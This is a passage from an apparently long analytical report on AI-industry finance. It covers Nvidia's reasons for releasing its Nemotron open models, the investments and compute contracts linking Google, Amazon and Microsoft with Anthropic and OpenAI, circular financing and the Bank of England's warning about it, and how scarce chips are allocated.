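| Nvidia's fiscal year, ending in January | Commitments at October 2025 | Commitments at July 2026 |
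|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1 billion (last quarter) | |
| 2027 | $6 billion | $3 billion (second half) |
| 2028 | $6 billion | $8 billion |
| 2029 | $5 billion | $7 billion |
| 2030 | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| 2031 | $4 billion, with later years | $4 billion |
| 2032 and later | | $1 billion |
| Total | $26 billion | $29 billion |

The headline figure was therefore a loose reading of the first filing, although Nvidia's executives confirmed the plans to WIRED and may already have intended to use much of the capacity for models. Neither total is a budget for Nemotron alone, and both leave out salaries and the computers that Nvidia owns.

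Even so, the figure allows a rough estimate of the extra sales Nvidia needs to cover the spending. Spread evenly over five years, $26 billion is $5.2 billion a year. That is 1.2% of data-centre sales, which were $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or about $430 billion a year. At the 74.8% gross margin Nvidia reported for that quarter, it would need about $7.0 billion of additional sales a year, an increase of 1.6%. In the most expensive year of the newer schedule, it would need an increase of 2.5%.

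Nvidia also gets some of the money back, because cloud providers buy its chips to supply the capacity. If they spent half of each dollar on Nvidia hardware (a hypothetical share), Nvidia would recover about 37 cents as gross profit.

This arithmetic shows that Nvidia can afford the models, but not that they pay for themselves. Nvidia has not published an estimate of how many chips Nemotron helps it sell. It also reported supply constraints in its filing for the July quarter, so extra demand would gain it little now. The benefit would come later, because Nvidia has promised to buy $279 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, most of it by January 2029, and will need customers for the resulting chips.

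### Whether cheap models sell more chips

The economic argument is that models and chips are complements. Part of what a company pays for a closed model is the developer's margin. A free model removes that margin, so the company can afford to use more AI, all of which runs on chips.

Nvidia shares this view. It told investors in August 2026 that demand for open models "promotes use of our products worldwide". It said in its annual report that it had been releasing open models faster "in support of market development". When Nvidia launched Nemotron 3, Jensen Huang, its chief executive, spoke of turning advanced AI into "an open platform" for developers. Nvidia did not describe the models as a source of income in their own right in any of these statements.

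However, free models raise chip sales only if people use them much more than they would have used closed models. In a hypothetical example, a closed model costs a customer $1 per task, of which 20 cents eventually pays for Nvidia hardware. An open model costs 25 cents, of which 10 cents pays for Nvidia hardware. Customers who switched to the open model would have to run more than twice as many tasks for Nvidia's sales to rise.

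| Model | Tasks | Customer's bill | Nvidia's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1,000 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Open, same use | 1,000 | $250 | $100 |
| Open, double the use | 2,000 | $500 | $200 |
| Open, same budget | 4,000 | $1,000 | $400 |

When a customer switches from a closed model on Nvidia chips to an open model that halves spending on those chips for the same work, the effect on Nvidia depends on how much the customer then uses the model. If the customer only wants the same work done for less money, Nvidia loses half its sales to that customer. It gains only if use more than doubles. If the closed model runs on Google's or Amazon's chips instead, Nvidia has no sales to lose, so any switch to a model on Nvidia hardware is a gain.

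Nvidia reported that four hosting companies had cut AI costs to as little as a tenth by using open models on its Blackwell chips. This supports the claim that open models can be cheap, but the figure is a best case and does not measure how much more customers then bought. The link between models and hardware is more direct in Japan, where companies are building specialised models on Nemotron while Nvidia helps to set up national AI infrastructure. Japan might have bought the chips anyway, but a government that wants its own AI needs a model to run on them, and many countries have no strong model developer.

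Supporters of this argument tend to leave out that free models remove the margins developers use to pay for their next training runs. Nvidia warned in August that future demand may depend on whether customers, "including those developing open models", can earn enough to keep investing. A market full of free models would use many chips for inference but might have fewer companies able to buy 100,000 at once for training.

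Nvidia's message in December was "Own your own intelligence," according to *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026). Running models locally could increase chip sales in another way, because the same amount of work may require more hardware. A lab or hosting company can keep its chips busy by serving many customers in turn, while a company's own machine is often idle at night.

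### What Nvidia learns by training models

Kari Briski, who manages Nvidia's generative AI software, gave WIRED an engineering reason for building the models: "We build it to stretch our systems." A large training run tests storage and networking as well as chips, and Nvidia uses the results to plan new hardware.

The NVFP4 number format, for example, stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Four bits allow at most 16 different values, too few to describe billions of parameters accurately, so the format divides the parameters into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own multiplier.

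Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.12. The multiplier is then 0.02, and the format can store 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.12, along with their negatives. A parameter of 0.07 must be rounded to 0.06 or 0.08. If the numbers in another block are a hundred times smaller, its multiplier is also a hundred times smaller.

The multiplier takes 8 bits, which adds half a bit per parameter. If all of Ultra's parameters used NVFP4, they would take up about 310 gigabytes instead of 1,100. The chips then have less data to move and can calculate faster. The loss of accuracy is small. Ultra scored 47.7 on the Artificial Analysis index with NVFP4 weights and 48.2 at full precision.

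Rounding is riskier during training, because small errors can build up over trillions of tokens. Nvidia trained Ultra in NVFP4 and got a competitive model, which is far better evidence for a customer than a laboratory test. But Nvidia was already selling Blackwell chips designed for the format, so Ultra helped to show that an earlier decision was sound, and perhaps to refine it. It is harder to tell from outside whether earlier models led Nvidia to choose the format.

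Nvidia trains models to learn from them, but it could run the same tests and keep the weights private, as Google does with Gemini. Publishing the models makes sense if Nvidia wants other developers to copy its training method, since a developer that trains in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format, gets the most from Nvidia's chips.

### Keeping developers on Nvidia's chips

Google and Amazon already offer developers their own chips, Microsoft has its Maia chip, and OpenAI is designing its own. The Decoder argues that Nvidia's open models counter this competition by keeping developers on Nvidia hardware. A company that builds its product around Nemotron gets a model, training software and a number format that Nvidia designed to work together on its chips.

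Nemotron gives Nvidia a fairly weak hold on customers. The model works with widely used programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp, which also run on other companies' chips. Customers can use the full-precision weights where Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, is not available, and other chip makers support a similar format called MXFP4. A customer who leaves Nvidia would lose some speed and need engineers to test the model on the new chips, but would keep the model. A closed model such as Claude is much harder to move because customers cannot take the weights elsewhere.

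Nvidia warned investors that open models could reduce demand for its products if people mainly run them on competitors' platforms. This suggests a defensive motive for giving away models, since someone will publish good open models anyway and Nvidia would prefer that the popular ones run best on its hardware.

Nvidia also has reason to help its smaller customers. The largest cloud companies can afford to design chips, but most hosting firms and other businesses cannot. Free models give these firms something to sell or use without depending on an AI lab or a large cloud company. Nvidia's data-centre sales to hyperscale customers rose 102% in the year to the July quarter, while sales to other data-centre customers rose 138%. That fits the explanation, but the other customers include companies that rent capacity to the hyperscalers, and hyperscale sales grew faster in the following quarter.

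### An American alternative to Chinese models

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot release most of their weights, and their models have become the usual choice for companies that want the best open model. Nvidia increasingly presents its own models as the American alternative. IT之家 reports that in December 2026 Briski called open models essential to US leadership.

In July, Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter from technology companies in support of open-weight models, after a release from Moonshot. The letter called for "a strong, open ecosystem that diffuses into every sector" in the United States. It did not mention China or Moonshot (Fortune, 2026).

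Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, was more careful when he spoke to WIRED: "We're an American company, but we work with companies across the world." He added that Nvidia wanted the ecosystem to be "diverse and strong everywhere". His answer is closer to Nvidia's commercial position. If an American company runs the Chinese model Kimi on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia sells as much hardware as it would if the company ran Nvidia's own model, Nemotron. Customers headquartered in China also accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter, about 8% of the total.

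A Chinese model becomes a threat to Nvidia when it runs best on Chinese chips. The Decoder cites a report that DeepSeek trained a new model entirely on Huawei chips, which could encourage others to try them, but it also cites reports that DeepSeek still uses Nvidia's chips and had technical problems with Huawei's. If the first report is right, Nvidia needs strong open models that run best on its hardware, and where those models come from matters less.

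Nvidia may also have a political motive. It needs US government licences to sell advanced chips in China, and officials are probably more willing to listen to a company that also supplies open American models. Some customers, including parts of government, may refuse to use Chinese models. For them, Nemotron is the strongest option they can run themselves.

Of these explanations, the best fit for what Nvidia publishes is that free models increase demand for its chips. If Nvidia only wanted to test its hardware, it would not release training data, and if it only wanted an American champion, it could sell the models. Its wish to keep developers on its hardware explains details such as the NVFP4 number format. The political argument is more visible in Nvidia's recent announcements than in its early releases, so it probably strengthened an existing plan.

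### Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Nvidia has invested in companies that its Nemotron models compete with, so the value of those investments depends on its competitors' success. At the end of July 2026, Nvidia held $99 billion of shares and similar investments and had agreed to invest $25 billion more. Those totals also include investments in cloud companies, firms that finance data centres, and others.

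Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10 billion in November 2025 and OpenAI $30 billion in February 2026. How much it has paid them is less clear. In November 2025 it had only a letter of intent with OpenAI, and in a later passage that the blog longform.social quotes, it warned that the talks might not lead to an agreement.

These promises total $40 billion. Nvidia added a net $31.0 billion to all its private shareholdings in the six months to July, so it probably had not paid the whole amount in that period. Nvidia also committed $10 billion in the private share sale at Anthropic's listing in November, which may or may not be the money it promised a year earlier.

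Fortune (2025), using PitchBook data, almost certainly overstates Nvidia's October 2025 investment in OpenAI at $6.6 billion. Osmonbekov reports that Nvidia spent only $4.95 billion in total on other companies' stock in the nine months to late October that year. The $6.6 billion is more likely the size of a whole funding round with several investors.

Nvidia's largest exposure to OpenAI is an August 2026 agreement to cover up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a data-centre campus in Ohio if OpenAI defaults. The guarantee takes effect in nine stages, the first due in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, and shrinks as OpenAI pays. It ends early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions, under 20-year leases.

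This exclusivity does more to keep OpenAI on Nvidia's chips than any open model could. It also gives Nvidia a strong reason to want OpenAI to stay financially healthy, because if Nemotron succeeded and drove OpenAI into default, Nvidia could lose far more than the models are ever likely to earn.

OpenAI already matters to Nvidia's sales. In its filing for the July quarter, Nvidia wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's cloud customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words. Anthropic first agreed to run on Nvidia's systems more recently, in November 2025. "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI," Huang said that month. "We run them all." Because Nvidia supplies these competing developers, it has little need to choose a winner among them.

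### DGX Cloud and the cloud providers

Nvidia began competing with another group of its customers, the cloud providers, when it launched DGX Cloud in 2023. It rented capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle, much of it on chips it had sold them, and resold it to businesses with its own software. A bank could therefore rent Nvidia chips in a Microsoft data centre from either company. Microsoft earned something either way, but when Nvidia was the seller, it set the price and dealt with the bank.

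Nvidia's filings suggest that its DGX Cloud business has become less important. In October 2025 Nvidia listed DGX Cloud among the products of its main division and as one use of the $26 billion. By July 2026 Nvidia had dropped the name from both descriptions. The change is consistent with Nvidia using most of the capacity for its own research, but does not prove that it closed the service.

Nvidia now supports smaller cloud companies instead of competing with them for customers. Under an arrangement it introduced in 2026, a cloud company buys Nvidia's systems and Nvidia promises to rent any capacity the company cannot sell. The cloud company can take capacity back when another customer offers more, and Nvidia may receive a share of that revenue. These promises totalled $36 billion in July. Nvidia has also bought shares in such companies, including another $2 billion of CoreWeave stock, according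 to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026).

The large clouds may dislike this as much as they disliked DGX Cloud. Nvidia no longer competes for their customers so openly, but it lowers the risk for companies that do. Its own risk is greater, because if demand for AI computing falls, it must pay for unused capacity just as its chip sales drop.

### How much Nemotron threatens the labs

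Nvidia presents Nemotron as a partial replacement for the labs' models. When it launched Nemotron 3, it recommended sending hard tasks to closed frontier models and the rest to Nemotron. Aravind Srinivas, head of the search company Perplexity, described a router that works this way. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Decision, due in mid-December 2026, is a small model that can be used to decide whether a request needs a larger model or a person.

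When an agent routes its easy calls to Nemotron instead of a lab's models, the lab loses a smaller share of its revenue than of its calls. Suppose the agent makes 80 easy calls that would cost 1 cent each on the lab's models and 20 hard ones that would cost 20 cents each. If the easy calls move to Nemotron, the lab loses 80% of the calls but only 80 cents of the $4.80 it would have earned, or 17%. It would lose more if Nemotron improved enough to handle some of the hard calls.

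Nvidia also has little reason to refuse chips to a lab in order to help Nemotron. A cloud provider that cuts off a rival may win users for its own high-margin model. Nvidia gives Nemotron away, so it earns little from a user who switches beyond the profit on the chips that run the model. If it refused to supply a lab, it would lose the profit on all the lab's chips and regain only part of it from users who switched. In a shortage, Nvidia might lose nothing because another customer would buy the chips, but it would still gain little.

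The labs' dealings with Nvidia support this. Anthropic agreed to adopt Nvidia's chips and accept its money a month before Nemotron 3 appeared, when Nvidia had already been publishing models for two years. OpenAI accepted the Ohio guarantee after Nemotron 3 Ultra was available. Mistral, which sells models closer to Nemotron in ability, joined the coalition building the next version. But all three need chips or money from Nvidia, so they may be cooperating despite some resentment.

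The labs have more to fear from what other companies do with the material. Nvidia's named early adopters include Cursor, which sells a programming tool, and the software companies Palantir and ServiceNow, all of which have many business users. With Nvidia's weights, data and practice tasks, such a company can train a model for its own product without paying for pre-training. The model would need to match GPT or Claude only on the work the company's customers do, and each company that succeeded would become Nvidia's customer instead of the labs'.

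## Google and Amazon as investors, suppliers and rivals of the same developers

Google and Amazon charge for their AI models, unlike Nvidia, which gives its models away, so they gain revenue when a customer leaves Anthropic's Claude for Google's Gemini or Amazon's Nova. Together they own 28% of Anthropic, and they rent it computing power on chips they designed. Amazon has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival.

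### Google and Anthropic

Google first invested in Anthropic in 2023, paying $300 million for roughly 10%, and later rounds brought its total investment above $3 billion, according to Eastern Mirror. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Google promised $10 billion in cash at a $350 billion valuation, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. The contract lets Google tie the $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), but Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published version. With revenue targets, Google would in effect be offering Anthropic money to sell more Claude, including to customers who might otherwise choose Google's own Gemini.

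Google also agreed to buy about $10 billion of shares at the November listing. The offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), so Google's 13.4% stake was worth roughly $200 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

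These non-voting shares give Google little formal control. An entity called Founder LLC has 50.1% of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Under Google's purchase agreement, if the full purchase would take Google past a set ownership threshold, Google gets fewer shares and lends the rest of the money through a note.

Most of the computing that Google supplies runs on its tensor processing units (TPUs). Running a language model mainly means multiplying large tables of numbers. A TPU does this in a grid of simple units that pass results directly to their neighbours, so it spends less time and energy than other designs on fetching numbers from memory. Amazon's Trainium chips use the same principle. Both are less flexible than Nvidia's chips, and a developer has to adapt its software to each.

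Anthropic arranged to receive one gigawatt of TPU capacity in 2026 and about 3.5 gigawatts more from 2027 through Broadcom, the chip company that supplies Google's TPUs. The April deal with Google added another five gigawatts, according to The Next Web. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic (2026) called the Broadcom agreement "our most significant compute commitment to date" and reported in the same announcement that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

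By November, Anthropic had promised Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, as Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The contract includes a true-up, so Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum. The figure excludes further TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which is estimated to cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

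Google sells Anthropic's Claude alongside its own Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud service for AI models. It earns a fee when a customer picks Claude, but Gemini is a strong competitor. The Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, and Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.71 billion in the quarter to September, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

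The Next Web argues that Google's real aim is to build TPUs so deeply into Anthropic's systems that leaving would be too expensive. Anthropic describes its chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD as "a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). If Anthropic can easily move work between these chips, Google has less leverage than The Next Web suggests. However, Anthropic was addressing investors and had good reason to play down its dependence on any one supplier.

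### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026, when it added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if certain commercial milestones were met, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Deepens Anthropic Ties With Up to $25 Billion Investment*. Rijo's account of the contracts suggests that these milestones depend on computing capacity, whereas Google's depend on revenue. By October, Amazon reported that it had invested $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), so it had probably paid $5 billion of the promised $20 billion.

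One of the published contracts caps Amazon's stake at 12%, but Amazon owned 14.6% at the listing. The cap may apply only in certain circumstances, or the companies may have changed it before the listing.

Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years and secured up to five gigawatts of capacity (Anthropic, 2026). The minimum spend in its listing documents is $110.0 billion through April 2036. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

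The contract covers several generations of Trainium, and Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips in April. Anthropic has also helped design the chips. A chip maker needs a large customer willing to adapt its software to a new chip, and a customer that trains frontier models is strong advertising for Amazon. Amazon now plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud at the end of 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's autumn earnings call. Amazon would then compete more directly with Nvidia, one of its main suppliers.

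Amazon resells Claude through Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models, where Anthropic counted more than 100,000 customers in April. Spending on Bedrock by the 500 largest US companies grew nearly sevenfold in a year. Anthropic gets 44% of its revenue through such marketplaces, down from 47% in 2025.

Amazon's own Nova models also compete for customers on Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that six to eight comparable frontier models would exist within two or three years and that most companies would use several. He thinks Bedrock could become as large as EC2, Amazon's service for renting out ordinary computers. If he is right, Amazon would make money through Bedrock whichever model a customer picked, so it would not have to count on Nova beating the others.

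### Amazon and OpenAI

OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS in November 2025, soon after Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. In February 2026, OpenAI and AWS expanded the contract by $100 billion over eight years, as GeekWire reported, and OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

Amazon promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion first and $35 billion when certain conditions are met (OpenAI). Tom's Hardware, citing The Information's sources, reports that the conditions may include a stock market listing or an undefined "AGI milestone". EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*, a second-hand account, adds that the $35 billion commitment ends if the companies terminate their collaboration agreement. If so, OpenAI would risk losing investment as well as a cloud contract if it fell out with Amazon.

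The funding round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money and $840 billion after it. At the $840 billion valuation, $15 billion buys about 1.8% of the company and $50 billion buys about 6%.

Amazon is the only outside cloud provider with the right to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's agent platform. The two companies are also jointly building software for Amazon to sell through Bedrock that lets an agent keep its memory and context from one step to the next, according to TechIntelPro. Amazon will use customised OpenAI models alongside its own Nova models in its consumer applications, reportedly including Alexa. Amazon is therefore OpenAI's investor, supplier, distributor, customer and competitor.

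Two months later Amazon made its April deal with Anthropic, and GeekWire described Amazon as using "the same playbook" with OpenAI and Anthropic. The rivalry between the two labs partly explains the timing. A week earlier, OpenAI had accused Anthropic of a "strategic misstep" in not buying enough computing power, and the new contract addressed that criticism. Each lab feared falling behind the other, and Amazon could sell capacity to both.

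Amazon had reasons to work with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude was also available on Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so it gave customers no special reason to choose AWS. Many AWS customers wanted OpenAI's models but could not buy them there while Azure had exclusive rights. Orders from a second frontier developer also make Amazon more certain of recovering the cost of designing new Trainium chips.

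Anthropic and OpenAI account for a large part of AWS's future business. At the end of September, AWS had $578 billion of signed orders still to deliver. Anthropic's minimum equals 19% of that. OpenAI's full $138 billion would equal another 24%, but OpenAI has probably already used part of its first contract.

### Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft made a smaller deal of the same kind in November 2025, when it promised Anthropic up to $5 billion and Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure. Anthropic's November 2026 filing lists a minimum commitment of $44.9 billion through June 2033. Either the companies have enlarged the order or the filing covers more than the announcement did. Anthropic may cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other firms were arriving late.

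Microsoft and Google bought more shares at the listing, as did five companies in the chip business: Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC's investment arm. Amazon didn't take part. The seven buyers paid about $26.0 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026), or 22% of the $117.6 billion that Anthropic raised, before fees, from the listing and the private sale.

| Supplier and developer | Investment promised since November 2025 | Developer's compute commitment |
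|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic | $10 billion, up to $30 billion on targets, and about $10 billion at the listing | At least $121.3 billion to July 2033 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $5 billion, and up to $20 billion on milestones | At least $110.0 billion to April 2036 |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $15 billion, and $35 billion on conditions | $138 billion, most of it over eight years |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, and an undisclosed amount at the listing | At least $44.9 billion to June 2033 |

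In every row, the developer has promised to spend more than the supplier has promised to invest. Anthropic's three commitments total $276.2 billion, about 31% of its signed commitments. Much of the rest goes to Broadcom ($161.2 billion for equipment leases) and SpaceXAI (up to $120.5 billion), which develops the competing Grok models.

### How circular payments work

If a cloud provider invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the provider's computing, the money returns to the provider as revenue. At AWS's operating margin of about 39% in the quarter to September 2026, the provider would make about $3.9 billion in operating profit on the sale. If new investors then bought shares in the developer at twice the earlier price, the provider would also record a gain on its existing shares.

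| Step | Provider's cash | Its revenue | Its profit before tax | Value of its shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invests $10 billion | −$10 billion | $0 | $0 | $10 billion |
| Sells $10 billion of computing | +$3.9 billion | $10 billion | $3.9 billion | $10 billion |
| Share price doubles | $0 | $0 | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Total | −$6.1 billion | $10 billion | $13.9 billion | $20 billion |

The provider has spent $6.1 billion and owns shares worth $20 billion, which it has in effect paid for with computing at cost price. This is a bargain only if the provider has spare capacity. In a shortage, another customer would have paid $10 billion for the same computing, so that is the real cost of the shares.

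Almost three quarters of the profit in the example comes from the rise in the share price, which brings in no cash and can reverse. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, gained $99.03 billion on its holdings in Anthropic, SpaceX and others in the second quarter, then lost $8.66 billion on such investments in the third, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Amazon's net income fell in the third quarter even though AWS's operating profit rose 55%. Amazon said this was mainly because a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic had raised its profit a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

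The same accounting can produce a loss at the developer. Anthropic raised part of its money by selling notes that convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed the noteholders, and it had to record the increase as a cost. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's first-half loss of about $80 billion to this effect. The notes' value is uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding it Up* that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

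In the most literal example of circular financing, Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent on its chips. The contract forbids Anthropic to draw the money in cash. Interest is normally 9% a year and is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion.

### The Bank of England's warning

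On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank believes this makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. It acknowledged that AI investment had supported global growth.

The Bank of England is concerned about much more than shares in AI developers. It expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, around 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It puts these companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion. That figure includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not a forecast of losses (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread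 Stress*, 2026).

Circular deals make such losses more likely to happen at the same time. If businesses cut their spending on AI, a cloud provider could lose both sales and share value, as could Nvidia. The cloud provider would also still have to repay what it borrowed for the data centres. In the year to September, Amazon invested $42.4 billion more cash than its operations brought in, so it has less room than before to absorb such a shock.

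Evidence also supports the charge of opacity. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen relationships, but both sides named only four of them. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the internet company Akamai, for example, but only Akamai's filings mention the commitment.

Cloud companies reply that customers do use the computing capacity. Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up", as D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Jassy has an obvious interest in saying so, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among those customers. The more important question is whether people outside this circle of companies pay for what the developers do with the chips.

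The description of Anthropic's computing spending as investors' money going round in a circle was largely accurate in early 2025 but is much less so now. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, so investors had to cover at least half of the bill. In the third quarter of 2026, computing cost $9.86 billion, or 58 cents for every dollar of sales, and Anthropic still had most of the money it had ever raised. Some of its revenue comes from its own suppliers, since Microsoft uses Claude in Copilot, but the cloud marketplaces mostly pass on payments from other businesses.

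The Bank's concern about a future fall in demand still applies. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion under its compute and infrastructure contracts in the year from October 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Even before the listing, it had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, so it looks able to cover that year's payments. But the commitments run for up to ten years, and its computing costs grew faster than its revenue in the third quarter.

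### Whether the stakes soften competition

Google's stake in Anthropic is now worth far more than the profit on its contract with the company. At Google Cloud's recent operating margin of 36%, the contract's minimum of $121.3 billion would bring Google about $44 billion in profit by 2033, while its shares are worth roughly $200 billion at the listing price. Amazon's stake is also worth far more than the profit on its contract. One might therefore expect both companies to compete less aggressively with Claude.

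A cloud provider's stake in a developer affects what it earns on each sale much less than the stake's total value suggests. When a customer chooses Gemini over Claude, Google bears only 13.4% of Anthropic's loss and keeps all of Gemini's gain. In an invented example, a customer buys $100 of Claude through a provider's marketplace. The provider keeps a $20 fee, makes $10 on the computing that Anthropic buys from it, and is entitled to $3 of Anthropic's $20 profit through a 15% stake. That totals $33, compared with the $50 the provider would earn by selling its own model.

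The provider could push its own model by making Claude harder to buy. Some customers would switch to the provider's model. The rest would buy Claude on another cloud, and the provider would lose its $20 fee but keep $13 from computing and its stake.

| Provider's position | Share of customers who must accept its own model for pushing to pay |
|---|---|
| No stake in Anthropic | More than 50% |
| 15% stake | More than 54% |
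| 15% stake, and Anthropic is spending less than its minimum | More than 43%, or fewer |

The provider's stake in Anthropic makes trying to take a customer from it slightly less attractive. As with Microsoft and OpenAI, the compute commitment has the opposite effect, which can be larger, because once Anthropic falls below its minimum, the provider keeps at least the $10 on computing even if it takes the customer.

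The companies' actions fit this arithmetic. Google has kept developing Gemini and Amazon has kept developing Nova while their stakes in Anthropic grew. They accepted non-voting shares, which give them little power to restrain Anthropic, and signed long contracts that require it to buy their computing. Amazon's later payments appear to depend on computing capacity. The investments look mainly like a way to secure a very large customer, with a chance to profit from its growth.

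Google and Amazon differ in how many Claude customers they could persuade to switch to their own models. Gemini is among the leading models, so Google can realistically offer it as a substitute for most uses of Claude. Google can also use every TPU that Anthropic doesn't take. Its stake in Anthropic is partly insurance, since Google makes money if businesses come to prefer Claude to Gemini.

Amazon could persuade fewer customers to accept its own Nova models, and has turned to OpenAI for models to use in its own applications. If it made Claude harder to buy, many customers could get it from Google or Microsoft, and some might move their other computing there as well. Amazon's promotion of OpenAI is a greater threat to Anthropic. Amazon owns a larger share of Anthropic than of OpenAI, which gives it a reason to favour Claude. But a business that builds its agents on OpenAI's Frontier through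 AWS is more likely to stay with Amazon than one that uses Claude, which is available on all three big clouds.

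## How much power a supplier has: shortages, cut-offs and switching

A cloud provider or chip maker that competes with a customer can make that customer wait longer for scarce chips, charge it more, give it worse service, or stop supplying it. Microsoft and Nvidia have explained how they ration chips. There is much less evidence on prices and service, and the best-known cut-offs involve access to AI models, not computing.

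### Who gets scarce chips first

Demand for Azure exceeded Microsoft's capacity throughout 2026. On the company's January earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood said that Microsoft allocates new GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, first to the growing use of its own applications, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, and then to its researchers and product teams. Azure customers get "the remainder". Hood said that Azure would have grown "over 40" percent if it had received all the GPUs added in the previous two quarters. It actually grew 39 percent, but her figure is only a minimum, so it can't be used to calculate how much growth Azure lost.

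Satya Nadella, the chief executive, defended this order on the same call. He said that winning a Copilot customer matters as much as winning an Azure customer, and that Microsoft did not want to "maximize just one business".

The order probably affects OpenAI less than it seems. Hood also said contracts with some of Microsoft's largest customers cover GPUs for their entire useful life. A developer with such a contract has a claim to its chips, while a customer that asks for extra capacity at short notice has to wait. OpenAI would have to wait only for computing beyond what it had already ordered.

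Training in-house models also uses little of Azure's capacity. The main training run for MAI-Base-2 used an estimated $58 million of computing, while Microsoft's cloud revenue for the year to June was more than $214 billion. Running Copilot, which has 30 million paying business users, probably takes far more chips, but many of its requests still run on OpenAI's models.

Outsiders cannot measure more precisely how Microsoft divides its capacity between its own products and large Azure customers such as OpenAI. In July the company gave no new figure for the split, although it had doubled its total capacity in two years (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). In October Hood said that demand still exceeded supply (Herrera, 2026).

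Nvidia has to divide its chips among companies that compete with one another. "We allocate fairly," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. In an April 2026 interview, he said that Nvidia looks at customers' forecasts and purchase orders, then supplies customers in the order they placed their orders, according to SemiWiki. A customer whose data centre isn't ready may lose its place. Huang also said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and keeps to the prices it has quoted, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA ‘Never’ Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder* (2026).

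This method favours companies that can order early and finish their data centres on time, which tend to be the largest cloud providers. Fixed prices also make a place in the queue valuable. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and a customer would pay $45,000 to have it now. If Nvidia moved that customer back in the queue, the customer could lose up to $15,000 per chip, or $1.5 billion on an order of 100,000, without any change in the price.

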